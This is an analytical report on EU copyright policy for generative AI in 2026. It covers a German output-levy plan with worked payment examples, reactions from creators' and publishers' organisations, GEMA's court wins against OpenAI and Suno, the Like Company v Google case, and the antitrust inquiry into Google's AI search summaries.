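Another limit of licensing is that, even when a deal succeeds, a publisher or label may own the rights and keep much of the money. Drexl notes that licensing exclusive rights does not in itself guarantee creators fair pay, and that publishers increasingly use AI themselves, at creators' expense. Senftleben's *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (2026) contrasts the trend towards individual deals with the possible advantages of collective payment.

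| | German output plan | Payment for training | Licensing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company pay? | When its system generates competing content in the EU | When it copies works to build a model | When it agrees a contract |
| Can a rights holder refuse? | Yes, by opting out | Depends on the law | Yes, by opting out |
| Does it reach models trained abroad? | Yes | Only with a special rule | Only if EU law applies or the company wants a deal |
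| Does a songwriter who never opts out get money? | Probably, if she counts as having left her work open | Yes, if the right covers her | Usually not |
| What is hardest to establish? | Which output competes | Which works the company copied | What one work is worth |

These options can be combined. In February 2026 Initiative Urheberrecht favoured requiring permission before training, together with licensing markets and an output payment. The German plan also mixes options, since it keeps licensing for those who opt out.

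### An invented example

The following figures are invented. The reports on the German paper give no rate and do not show that the payment would depend on revenue.

Suppose a company earns €500 million a year from a chatbot in the EU, and a law makes it pay rights holders 2 per cent of the revenue from output that competes with their work. If 10 per cent of the output counts as competing, so does 10 per cent of the revenue, and the company pays 2 per cent of €50 million, or €1 million. If 60 per cent counts, it pays 2 per cent of €300 million, or €6 million.

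The company has the same model, customers and income in both cases, and only the definition differs. A narrow definition might include songs, stories, illustrations and news articles, while a broad one might add advertising copy, translations, product photographs and computer code. Cornelißen thinks it natural to include an advertising text or a generated image, but finds it completely unclear whether code or a list of software tests would count. Programmers use chatbots heavily, so including code could change the result a great deal.

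Even a clear definition would be hard to apply, because an AI company can see what it generates for a customer but usually not what the customer does with it. A poem for a grandmother's birthday probably replaces nothing that anyone would have bought, but the same poem on a greeting card sold in a shop might.

One solution is to classify whole services instead of individual outputs. A music generator would then count as fully competing, and one with €500 million in revenue would owe €10 million. For a general chatbot, the percentage of output that competes would have to be estimated, perhaps from a sample of conversations, and both the company and the collecting societies would have an incentive to dispute the estimate.

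The rate matters just as much. At 5 per cent instead of 2, the pools would be €2.5 million and €15 million. Somebody also has to decide what the rate should reflect. The government, quoted by Schwarzkopp, wants to give rights holders "a fair share of the value created" (translated) by AI systems in the EU, which suggests a percentage of income. By contrast, the Court of Justice requires compensation for private copying to reflect the harm to rights holders.

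The harm could be much larger than a small percentage of AI revenue. In a February statement, GEMA cited studies, one of which it had commissioned with its French counterpart, that put musicians' expected losses from generative AI at 24 to 27 per cent of income. A rate meant to cover losses that large would probably have to be far above 2 per cent.

Revenue is also hard to use as a basis for payments, because many people use chatbots for free and some companies include AI in an office package without a separate price. If only paid subscriptions count, a company could generate millions of competing texts for free users and owe nothing for them.

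The government warned that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available. In this example, the payment would account for a small part of that effect. It would be 0.2 per cent of revenue in the narrow case and 1.2 per cent in the broad one. If the company passed all of it on, a €20 monthly subscription would cost 4 cents or 24 cents more. Proving how it had trained its model could easily cost the company more than the payment, especially if it had to retrain the model.

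The sums look quite different to creators. Suppose the collecting society keeps 10 per cent for its costs and 300,000 rights holders have left a total of 30 million works open to training.

| Share of output that competes | Pool | After costs | Per rights holder, if all get the same | Per work, if all works count the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1 million | €0.9 million | €3 | 3 cents |
| 60% | €6 million | €5.4 million | €18 | 18 cents |

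If the money is split equally per person, the songwriter gets €3 or €18 a year from this company, depending on how competition is defined. If it is split equally per work, she gets 3 or 18 cents for her single lyric, while a publisher with an archive of 100,000 articles gets €3,000 or €18,000. Her payment therefore depends more on the distribution rule, which changes it a hundredfold, than on the definition of competition, which changes it sixfold.

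Neither rule is very fair. Paying each person equally would give someone who has posted one poem as much as a novelist with thirty books. Paying equally for each work would reward anyone who uploads large amounts of text, perhaps including AI-generated text. A society could instead use sales or broadcasts as a rough measure of value, but the songwriter who only posts on her own website would have neither. Several companies would pay into a real scheme, so the amounts could be larger, but the same choices would determine who got the money.

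The songwriter may not be the one who chooses between leaving her work open and opting out. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), a judgment of the Munich regional court, quotes agreements in which composers and music publishers transferred to the claimant, a collecting society, the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems, for both training and output. If she had signed such an agreement, her society might decide whether AI companies could train on her song for free, and so whether she could share in the pool.

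Publishers would probably want part of the money too. VG Wort used to pay them a fixed share of its levy income, but Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that it had no right to do so. VG Wort then had to ask publishers to return several years of payments. Since then, the 2019 Copyright Directive has allowed member states to give publishers a share of the compensation for uses permitted by a copyright exception. Lawmakers would have to decide whether publishers should also get a share of a payment triggered by AI output.

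## How did authors, musicians and collecting societies react?

Three creators' organisations are known to have responded to the November request by 6 December, and all welcomed it. Tobias Holzmüller, the head of GEMA, called it "a significant step" (translated) on LinkedIn and wrote that Europe was at last making progress on laws against the theft of copyrighted content by AI. GESAC, the umbrella body of European authors' collecting societies, described it as "a strong signal" (translated) and saw growing recognition that creators' rights and pay need legislation. Schlinger reported both comments on 23 November. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' collecting societies across Europe, listed fair pay, transparency about training data and enforcement of opt-outs as the main issues, and put the number of states making the request at fourteen, not fifteen.

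The praise was predictable, since GEMA is suing AI companies and GESAC (2026) had welcomed the culture ministers' May debate in similar terms, calling its message "strong and clear". Holzmüller and GESAC commented before dpa reported the details of the German plan for output payments on 27 November. They praised the call for legislation in general, without committing to any particular payment method.

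Some rights holders had lobbied for the request beforehand. On 19 November, Burnod (2026) reported in *IA et droit d'auteur* that French rights holders' representatives were pressing President Emmanuel Macron and members of his government to support the initiative, which twelve states were then expected to back. A day later, France was among the fifteen states behind the request. It may have decided late, but it is not clear that the lobbying persuaded it.

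No response had appeared from the International Federation of Musicians, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA) or the Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA), which represents the collecting societies of screenwriters and directors. The SAA and ECSA had set out their views earlier, as had organisations of book writers. Those earlier positions show much more about what kind of law creators want than the November comments do.

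### What the authors' societies want

GESAC (2026), which speaks for 32 societies with more than 1.2 million creators, asked the Commission for a new law on generative AI in a submission dated 24 June. It argued that neither reopening the 2019 Copyright Directive nor changing how the Commission applies the AI Act would solve the problem.

GESAC mainly wants control over AI output. It asked lawmakers to confirm that authors' existing exclusive rights cover what an AI system generates, even if nobody can recognise an individual work in it. The AI company would then have to pay, and so would broadcasters, online platforms and venues that use AI-generated music. This goes further than the German plan, which would charge only AI providers.

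GESAC presents this as a clarification, but it would be a large change, because a generated song that resembles no earlier song is normally not a copy of one. GESAC argues that AI output "necessarily uses and embodies protected works" because the system learned from them. The same could be said of a human songwriter who grew up listening to the radio. GESAC seems to have recognised this problem, since it suggested a new exploitation right as an alternative.

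GESAC's second main demand is a presumption of use, like the one GEMA proposed in February. It would apply if an AI company refused to cooperate with collecting societies or gave only vague information about its data. GESAC wants the presumption to cover both training and later uses, such as when a chatbot fetches a text to answer a question.

GESAC warned the Commission against a central register of opt-outs and against mediation without new rights to back it up. In its view, both would only delay compliance. GESAC also opposed any widening of the research exception, which Creative Commons supports.

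The submission quotes a line from the Commission's May call for evidence that the Commission's short summary omits. According to that line, the options may include "potential new measures to enable appropriate remuneration for creators", in addition to better information and mediation. The Commission is therefore closer to the fifteen governments on payment than its summary suggests. It had listed payment as a possible option six months before they asked for it, although the line does not specify who would pay or for what. According to GESAC, Virkkunen also acknowledged in the May debate that the existing rules needed targeted additions.

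### Permission or payment?

Creators' organisations agree that AI companies should pay, but they differ on whether the law should guarantee payment or strengthen the right to refuse so that companies have to negotiate. Their positions depend largely on who still owns the rights.

Suppose the songwriter from the earlier examples joins a collecting society and a record label releases a recording of her song. She owns the rights in the words and melody, and her society licenses them. A session guitarist played on the recording for a flat fee and signed his rights over to the label, which owns the rights in the recording.

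If an AI company licenses a recording, the label gets the money, and the guitarist who played on it gets a share only if his contract provides for one. The songwriter needs a separate deal because the label cannot license her song along with the recording. GESAC complained in June that the few existing licences were mostly between major rights holders and global AI companies, often to settle American lawsuits, and that European authors and composers received nothing from them.

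EU law already has two ways of paying people like the guitarist. One applies to radio, where labels and musicians share a payment but cannot stop a station from playing a commercially released recording. The other applies to the rental of recordings and films. A performer who transfers the rental right to a producer keeps a right to fair payment that no contract can remove. The producer can still refuse rental.

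Either model could be extended to AI, with different results for the three of them:

| | Licensing alone | Payment replaces permission, as for radio | Payment on top of a licence, as for rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter who has kept her rights | Her society can refuse or negotiate a price | She is paid but cannot refuse | She can refuse, and gains little extra |
| Session guitarist on a flat fee | Usually nothing | A share by law | A share by law |
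| Record label | Can refuse or negotiate a price | A share by law, but cannot refuse | Can refuse, but may get a lower price |

Record labels have good reason to dislike the radio model, in which the law would let AI companies use recordings for a fixed payment. Warner's deal with Suno and Universal's with Udio settled lawsuits that the labels could bring only because they claimed a right to refuse the use of their recordings. Under the radio model, they would have had much less to bargain with.

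Under the rental model, the label keeps that right but could still lose money. If an AI company is willing to spend €100 on a recording and must pay €20 of that to a performers' society, the label will probably get at most €80.

Performers' organisations have made the clearest demand for a statutory right. AEPO-ARTIS's *Performers call upon the EU institutions to guarantee performers fair remuneration* (2026), which dates from no later than February, calls for a remuneration right that collecting societies would administer and that would apply whether or not the rights holder has opted out of the mining exception. AEPO-ARTIS also wants compensation for past training, which it considers illegal.

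The opt-out is of little use to most performers. In a comment on the Commission's consultation about opt-out standards, AEPO-ARTIS pointed out that performers often don't control where their work appears online or the file itself. A guitarist, for example, cannot edit the robots.txt file of his label or of a streaming service.

This could also leave him worse off under the German plan, which would pay only those who let AI companies train on their works for free. If the label opted out to sell its own licence, he might lose his share of the collective payment and get nothing from the licence. AEPO-ARTIS proposed a right that didn't depend on the opt-out, which would avoid this.

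Screenwriters and directors are in a similar position, because they usually transfer their rights to a producer. SAA's *EU Commission call for evidence on EU copyright rules* (2026), published on 25 June, proposes a remuneration right for each act of training and for the later use of works to generate output. The SAA also wants lawmakers to confirm that the mining exceptions do not cover generative AI. Companies would then need permission and would still have to pay the writers and directors, much as in the rental model.

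Streaming companies are challenging a Belgian law that guarantees authors and performers payment for streaming, regardless of their contracts. The case, Streamz, may affect how far governments can go with such rights. The SAA noted in June that it was before the Court of Justice and likely to have an impact across Europe.

Songwriters have more to lose if a payment replaces permission, because many still hold their rights through a collecting society. GEMA has offered AI companies a licence since 2024 and asks for 30 per cent of their net income from generative AI. Without a right to refuse, it could not insist on its own price, and it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to set a statutory rate that high.

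A composer who has signed a buy-out contract is closer to the guitarist's position. The composer gives up all or part of the rights for a single, often low, payment. GESAC and ECSA held an event against the practice at the European Parliament in February, where they blamed mainly American video-on-demand platforms, according to GESAC. In its June submission, GESAC asked for a rule on fair pay that companies could not avoid by choosing American law. It also cited Netflix contracts that required voice actors to let AI train on their voices. German voice actors had boycotted the company over these contracts.

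Other creators want both to be asked for permission and to be paid. ECSA and twelve other organisations, whose members include journalists, translators, illustrators and visual artists, wrote to members of the European Parliament in October 2025. ECSA's *Joint voting recommendations on the proposed amendments* (2025) supports amendments on fair pay, on the right to authorise or refuse use by AI, and on voluntary licences for each sector. It opposes a new exception for generative AI. The worry is that lawmakers would pair a right to payment with a general permission to copy, as they did with private copying.

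Book writers objected more strongly to the exception itself. On 29 May, the European Writers' Council's *Council of Europe says "Yes to Authors' Rights"* (2026) urged the Commission to follow a resolution by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a 46-nation body separate from the EU. The writers' group understood the resolution as rejecting the use of the mining exceptions for AI. In June, NOPA, the Norwegian society of composers and lyricists, called the opt-out ineffective and asked for a revised framework in its *Submission to the European Commission* (2026).

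Musicians outside the EU also have an interest in its copyright law, because their songs sell there. In July, the Ivors Academy, which represents British and Irish songwriters and composers, appealed to the Irish government, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026. The academy wanted the Irish prime minister to champion legislation that "protects, remunerates and empowers music creators" (Glynn, 2026, *The Ivors Academy urges Irish government to "use EU presidency to lead"*).

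Legal scholars in the European Copyright Society have supported a payment to creators that would apply even when rights owners have opted out or granted a licence. In a February 2025 opinion, they wrote that authors and performers should receive fair pay even if someone else has licensed a dataset containing their work, and suggested that remuneration rights might be one way to do this (ECS, 2025). That would help a guitarist without taking away a songwriter's right to refuse. It is probably the best compromise among creators, but AI companies would have to deal with both the rights owner and a collecting society.

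Meanwhile, the societies are preparing to negotiate under existing law. In its 2026 annual report, the French body that oversees collecting societies advised seven of them, including the music society Sacem, to agree on common principles for their first AI licences, according to *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (Loupia, 2026). Common principles would make it harder for an AI company to get a cheap licence from one society and then use it as a benchmark for the others.

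### What GEMA won against OpenAI

GEMA has already shown that creators can win under existing law. On 11 November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled largely in its favour against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the Helene Fischer hit "Atemlos". ChatGPT had printed the lyrics in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court rejected both arguments. It held that a model contains a copy of a lyric if people can retrieve the lyric from it, even though the model holds it only as numbers spread across its weights. It also held that printing the lyric for a user was a further infringement, for which OpenAI was responsible.

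The court accepted that the mining exception can cover copies made to assemble and analyse training data. But the exception is meant to let people extract information, such as patterns in language, from works. A model that has memorised a lyric has kept a copy of the lyric itself, which the exception does not cover.

The judgment was not final when it was delivered, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. GESAC relied on the judgment in June 2026 without mentioning a decision on appeal. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached a different view about an image generator. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, it held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures.

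GEMA also sued Suno. According to GESAC, GEMA entered song lyrics and a few details, such as the genre, and got music nearly indistinguishable from the original recordings. By July 2026 the Munich court had ruled in that case as well. According to a caption in Schwarzkopp's article, Suno disagrees with the judgment and is considering its options, including an appeal. The Danish society Koda sued Suno in November 2025 over songs including Aqua's "Barbie Girl".

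These cases and the advocate general's opinion of 3 November 2026 in the Like Company case weaken the claim that creators can do nothing without new legislation. Rhein-Zeitung's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reported that, according to the opinion, chatbots can infringe copyright under existing law.

But the cases mostly help the owners of famous songs. Models are more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in their training data, and the lyrics of a hit are on hundreds of websites. A lyric that appears once, on a songwriter's own site, may influence the model slightly without being retrievable. Cornelißen sees this as the problem the German plan is meant to address.

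An AI company could also respond to the ruling by filtering lyrics out of its chatbot's answers. On the Munich court's reasoning, the copy inside the model would still be unlawful, but GEMA would find it much harder to prove that the copy existed. GESAC reported in June that widely used models still stored lyrics on a large scale despite the judgment. The case for a presumption of use is therefore stronger than the case for declaring that memorised lyrics are copies, because the Munich court has already ruled that they are.

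The ruling also does not help with songs that compete with human work without reproducing it.

### How much income are creators losing?

The creators' organisations support their demands with forecasts of lost income. GESAC's submission lists four, all linked to collecting societies:

| Society | Who did the study | Creators covered | Forecast loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA and Sacem | Goldmedia | Music, Germany and France | 27% by 2028 |
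| SGAE | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and Know Media | Music, Spain | Up to 28% by 2028 |
| Koda | HBS Economics | Music, Denmark | 28% by 2030 |
| CISAC | PMP Strategy | Music and audiovisual, worldwide | 24% (music) and 21% (audiovisual) by 2028 |

The consultancy PMP Strategy carried out the broadest study in December 2024 for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. The SAA also relies on it. The consultants interviewed people in the industry and used market data to project how fast sales of AI-generated music and video would grow. They then estimated what share of those sales would replace human work. They expected AI-generated music to account for about 20 per cent of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028, and 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background music for films and advertisements.

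The 24 per cent figure depends heavily on those estimates, since nobody could observe in 2024 what listeners and advertisers would choose in 2028. If AI music took half as much of the market, the loss would be roughly half as large. The four forecasts are close together, which is only somewhat reassuring, because they all address the same question at an early stage of the technology and were all backed by societies that want AI companies to pay. The forecasts may still be right, but a government should want to see an independent one.

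The percentages are also easy to misread, because a forecast like this normally compares creators' income with what they would have earned without AI, not with what they earn today. Suppose composers earn €100 million now and would have earned €125 million in 2028 without AI. A 24 per cent loss would leave them with €95 million, only 5 per cent less than today.

The forecasts can now be checked against some evidence. GESAC cites figures from the streaming service Deezer, which found in April 2026 that 44 per cent of newly uploaded music was AI-generated. But in October Deezer reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that such tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of these tracks' streams were fraudulent, typically because someone used bots to play them and collect royalties.

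A share of 1 to 3 per cent would have to grow at least sixfold in about two years to reach the 20 per cent of streaming revenue that PMP Strategy expected by 2028. However, Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the share may be higher on services that do not. Most of the harm may also occur outside streaming. A fan who wants a particular singer won't easily accept a substitute, but a shop that needs background music might. GESAC's members report that some businesses already use AI music to avoid paying royalties, although GESAC gives no figures.

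The size of the loss matters legally as well as politically. In the preamble to the 2019 Copyright Directive, EU legislators rejected compensation for text and data mining because they expected the harm to be minimal. That reasoning would be hard to defend for commercial AI if creators could show that they were losing even 5 per cent of their income to AI. They would still have to show that the loss came from the use of their works and not just from a cheaper competitor, and none of these percentages is evidence of that.

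Actual payments would be better evidence. Collecting societies know what each composer earned, and from which uses, before and after music generators became widely available in 2023 and 2024. They could compare composers of background music, who are easy to replace, with those whose income comes mostly from live concerts. If AI is already displacing human work, the first group's royalties should have fallen relative to the second group's.

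## How did news and book publishers react?

By 6 December 2026, neither broadcasters nor the European associations of newspaper, magazine, book and scientific publishers had publicly responded to the November request. This is a little surprising, because news and book publishers had both campaigned for new rules in October. They would probably welcome the request, but they don't all need the same law. News publishers mainly worry about chatbots that use their articles to answer questions, while book publishers mainly worry about AI training.

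News publishers had pressed the EU all year. On 10 March, three associations of newspaper and magazine publishers welcomed the European Parliament's resolution on copyright and AI and asked the Commission to act swiftly, in EMMA's *European Press Publishers welcome adoption of EP report on Copyright and GenAI* (2026). One of the three, News Media Europe, which represents more than 2,700 news brands, answered the Commission's call for evidence in June. Its summary, *Call for Evidence on the review of the Copyright in the Digital* (2026), argues that independent journalism depends on press publishers "regaining control", a position closer to a right to refuse than to a levy.

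In October the campaign turned to AI search. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the 27th that the groups wanted EU and Canadian leaders to address AI search summaries at their summit in Montreal two days later. The groups hoped the summit declaration would include a pledge to monitor how AI services use news. On the 28th, *Verlegerverbände schließen Bündnis gegen KI-Risiken* (dpa-AFX, 2026) covered an alliance of German and Canadian newspaper and magazine publishers with a similar purpose.

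### How an AI answer costs a newspaper money

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town council has voted to close the library. In the past, someone who wanted to know more would use a search engine, see the headline and click on it. The newspaper could then show them advertisements and perhaps, after a few more visits, sell them a subscription.

Now suppose the reader asks an AI service the same question. The service searches the web, fetches the article, gives its model the text and the question, and displays the model's answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The reader learns that the library will close and has no reason to visit the newspaper's site. The newspaper paid a reporter to attend the council meeting but earns nothing from that reader.

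The best evidence that people click less comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. In July 2025 it published an analysis of browsing that March by 900 US adults who had agreed to let it track them. They made almost 69,000 Google searches, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent without one, and on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent.

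Google called Pew's method flawed. One weakness is that Google does not show summaries at random. They appear more often when people search with a question, and someone with a simple question might not have clicked on much anyway. The summaries therefore probably caused only part of the gap between 8 and 15 per cent.

Other figures measure publishers' traffic directly, and they vary a lot. Digital Content Next, an American association of online publishers, collected data from 19 members for May and June 2025. Their median traffic from Google search was 10 per cent lower than a year earlier, and 7 per cent lower for news brands. Using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, the Reuters Institute at Oxford reported in January 2026 that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third in the year to November 2025.

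Google disputes the trend. It said in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine to websites were roughly stable, though it did not publish the data. Both accounts could be true if people now click less on news sites and more on forums and videos. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in Google's ranking or falling interest in news. They are also at least a year old, and two of the three samples are American.

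A hypothetical regional newspaper gets 1 million visits a month from search. It earns €15 in advertising per thousand visits and sells one €100 subscription for every 5,000 visits. Search therefore brings in €15,000 a month from advertising and €20,000 from subscriptions, or €420,000 a year in total. Losing a third of those visits would cost the newspaper €140,000 a year.

A payment for training would do little about this. A model whose training ended in the spring can still answer questions from a December article, because the service fetches the article when someone asks. An AI company could pay once for training, or train on no news at all, and still use the newspaper's latest articles to answer questions every day.

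An output payment suits the problem better because a company would owe more as it answered more questions, but it might still be far too small. Under the hypothetical 2 per cent levy used earlier to illustrate the German plan, a publisher with an archive of 100,000 articles would get €3,000 or €18,000 a year from one AI company, depending on how much output counted as competing with human work. The regional newspaper would recover 2 per cent of its loss with €3,000 and 13 per cent with €18,000. Even at €18,000 each, it would need payments from about eight companies of that size to cover its full loss.

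Another drawback of the German plan for newspapers is that it would pay only those who let AI companies train on their works for free. A newspaper that opted out of training would get nothing for the readers it loses to AI answers. This condition is easier to defend for songs, because a music generator depends on what it learned in training, than for news, where training causes little of the damage.

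### The press publishers' right

News publishers already have a right that songwriters and book publishers lack. Article 15 of the 2019 Copyright Directive requires internet services to get permission from newspaper and magazine publishers in the EU before copying their articles or making them available to the public online. The right lasts two years from the start of the year after publication. It does not cover hyperlinks or "individual words or very short extracts". Publishers must give journalists an appropriate share of the income from the right. The text and data mining exception applies to this right too.

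Lawmakers designed Article 15 for news aggregators and social media, and governments have had to add rules to get platforms to pay. Italy lets its communications regulator, AGCOM, help set the price when a publisher and a platform cannot agree. Meta challenged this, and Szpunar, the advocate general in the Google case, also gave the opinion in that case. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) summarised his view that the publishers' right does not have the general nature of copyright. According to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*, he considered that the right aims to give publishers a fair share of what platforms earn, and that member states have some flexibility to make it effective.

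In September 2025, a Danish expert group recommended mandatory arbitration for disputes over press publications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Unlike mediation, arbitration could impose a price on an AI company that refused to agree to one.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice is now considering how Article 15 applies to chatbots. The publisher Like Company runs several Hungarian websites that earn money from advertising, including a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a special pool 25 metres long and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. The article mentioned neither.

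Like Company sued in Hungary, alleging that Google had infringed its rights continuously from June 2023 to May 2024. It relied on the press publishers' right and did not claim copyright in the articles. On 3 April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Two are about whether training involves reproduction and whether the mining exception covers it. The other two are about whether a chatbot that displays text partly identical to an article communicates that article to the public, and whether the provider is responsible for any copy in an answer that a user asked for.

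At the hearing in Luxembourg, a judge asked whether Google accepted that its models might memorise texts. Google's lawyer replied that nobody could completely rule this out, but that there was no evidence the model had reproduced particular articles in this case, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar treated the questions about training as hypothetical and concentrated on the answers given to users. He concluded that fetching an article to answer a question is an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 can apply to it, but that training is not. If the judges agree, a newspaper that objects to training will have to rely on copyright in its articles.

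According to Rijo, a chatbot can infringe the publishers' right by getting around a paywall or a block on bots to reach an article, or by giving an answer that follows the journalist's telling of the story so closely that it can replace the article. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this reuse. He also found that paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful. However, anyone may repeat the facts in an article, and the answer about the dolphins does not appear to infringe.

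This would not help the local newspaper much. If its article is freely accessible and the AI service replies in one plain sentence that the council voted to close the library, the service has probably taken only facts, but the reader still has no reason to click. Publishers probably lose many visits this way, because people who ask a chatbot about the news often just want to know what happened. Article 15 would protect a long feature or an interview better than a short news report.

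Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, suggests that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees and help online media survive. On Szpunar's reading, that seems too optimistic for most daily news. Google could avoid many of the fees by having Gemini give shorter, purely factual answers, and publishers would still lose visits to their sites.

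Others think Article 15 should cover even less. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study funded by Google, argues that Article 15 doesn't cover summaries that paraphrase a news article and stay within "very short extracts". In a comment on the case, the European Copyright Society warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. Large companies can afford licences for thousands of newspapers, but a European start-up probably can't.

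Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation of the digital economy, lists the case as under deliberation. The opinion came two months later than scheduled at the hearing, when Hong reported that the judgment would follow several months after the opinion. A ruling before spring 2027 therefore seems unlikely.

### The inquiry into Google

Szpunar's reading gives the most protection to publishers that block bots or put articles behind a paywall. A newspaper loses almost nothing by blocking a small AI company's crawler, but if it blocks Google, it risks losing the many readers who arrive through Google's search engine. When the European Commission opened its inquiry, Google used the same crawler for ordinary search results and for the AI summaries above them, so a publisher could not fully withdraw its articles from the summaries without harming its position in search.

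The Commission opened this formal antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google abused a dominant position by using publishers' content in its AI search features without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse and still keep their search traffic. The case also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI. News Media Europe strongly welcomed the investigation. EU antitrust cases have no legal deadline and often take several years.

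If the Commission finds an abuse, it can fine Google and order it to change its conduct, for example by letting publishers opt out of the AI summaries while staying in the search results. Such an order might help news publishers more than a change in copyright law, because they already have a right to refuse under Article 15 but often can't afford to use it.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar's opinion for its assumptions about the market. Schrepel counted 34, of which 18 have no source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and Schrepel points out that no competition authority has found this to be true.

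Even if publishers could freely withdraw from Google's summaries, they would have to do so together to put pressure on the company. If one newspaper withdrew its report on a national election, Google could take the same facts from dozens of others, and the newspaper would lose whatever visits the summary's links still brought. But competition law restricts how far rival publishers may coordinate.

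### Book publishers want to know what companies copied

On 6 October 2026, at the start of the Frankfurt Book Fair, the German book trade association, the Börsenverein, published an appeal for the regulation of AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *"Frankfurter Appell" fordert Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). Börsenblatt's *Auftakt der Frankfurter Buchmesse* (2026) reported that more than 100 publishers supported it immediately. Three days later, The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026) reported that more than 150 book publishers were asking the EU to make AI developers disclose the works they train on. This was probably the same appeal.

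The main demands in the Börsenverein's *Frankfurter Appell*, transparency about training data and effective means of enforcement, are also in the November request. A levy on output is not among the appeal's main demands. Book publishers might care less about a levy because someone who asks a chatbot about the plot of a novel may still buy the novel. Publishers of cookbooks and travel guides are in a weaker position, closer to that of newspapers, because a chatbot can supply a recipe or plan a trip.

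Most book publishers object above all to companies copying whole books. US court records show that Anthropic and Meta both downloaded books from pirate libraries. In the EU, the mining exception requires lawful access to a work, so it should not cover a pirated copy even if the publisher never opted out. The publisher already has the right it needs in such a case, but it must prove that the company copied the book, and the AI Act's public training summaries do not list individual titles.

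Specialists at the fair complained that the EU's AI rules help rights holders on paper but lack penalties for developers, according to Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*. The Commission can in fact fine a developer that breaches the AI Act's copyright duties, but a publisher cannot force it to act and would not receive the fine.

### Scientific publishers

The directive excludes scientific journals from the press publishers' right. Their publishers depend less on advertising than newspapers do, and more on subscriptions and publication fees that universities pay. When a chatbot summarises a journal article, the publisher loses no income immediately, but it may lose some later if researchers open the journal so rarely that the library cancels its subscription.

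The research exception matters more to these publishers because they cannot opt out of it. The Commission is considering improving access to protected works for research, which could leave these publishers with less to charge for. News Media Europe made the research exception one of three subjects in its June submission, so the concern extends beyond journals. News publishers may fear that a commercial developer could get material through a research partner instead of licensing it.

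Scientific publishers have also sold training rights. In 2024 the American publisher Wiley said it expected $44 million from two AI deals, and the owner of Taylor & Francis announced an agreement with Microsoft with an initial payment of about $10 million. Some academics complained that Taylor & Francis had not asked them first. Large archives of edited, specialised text are valuable for training, and a few companies own most of them, so a developer can license millions of articles in a single negotiation.

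### Publishers with and without deals

Some large news publishers have deals too. OpenAI signed agreements with Axel Springer in Germany in 2023, and with Le Monde in France, Prisa in Spain and the Financial Times in Britain in 2024. To varying degrees, the agreements cover both training and the display of news in ChatGPT's answers.

A publisher with such a deal sells permission to use its work, so it benefits from rules that make it harder for AI companies to copy without permission, such as a reliable opt-out or a duty to disclose what they copied. It has less reason to want a statutory payment that replaces permission, because the official rate could become the starting point for negotiations when its contract comes up for renewal.

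A small newspaper without a deal has no contract to protect, so almost any statutory rate would be better than what AI companies pay it now. Mandatory arbitration would also help, because AI companies could no longer ignore its requests to negotiate. A stricter opt-out would help much less, since the newspaper can already refuse to let its work be used and nobody has offered to pay for permission.

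Deals can even make things worse for publishers that don't have one. An AI service that has paid Le Monde can answer most questions about French politics from its articles and has little need to pay a smaller newspaper that covers the same events. A local newspaper is harder to replace, because it may have had the only reporter at a council meeting. But if the Court follows Szpunar, the AI service would be allowed to fetch a freely accessible article about the meeting and repeat the result of the vote without paying.

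## How did technology companies and other critics of new rules react?

Bitkom, Germany's main digital trade association, and CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, do not appear to have responded to the November call by 6 December 2026. Bitkom does not seem to have commented on the German plan for output payments either. In the summer, when the Commission was collecting views on its own plans, both groups had argued against new copyright rules for AI.

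Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) gives the best overview of who opposes what. It analyses all 432 replies to the Commission's call for evidence, which closed in June. Open Future is a think tank that promotes open access to knowledge, and it has its own proposal to defend. It used a language model to sort the replies, so its counts are approximate. The technology industry sent only 33 replies, while rights holders sent 241. Nineteen of the technology respondents wanted to keep the general mining exception as it is, and nine wanted the EU to clarify it. Forty respondents, mostly technology companies and business federations, opposed any new payment to rights holders.

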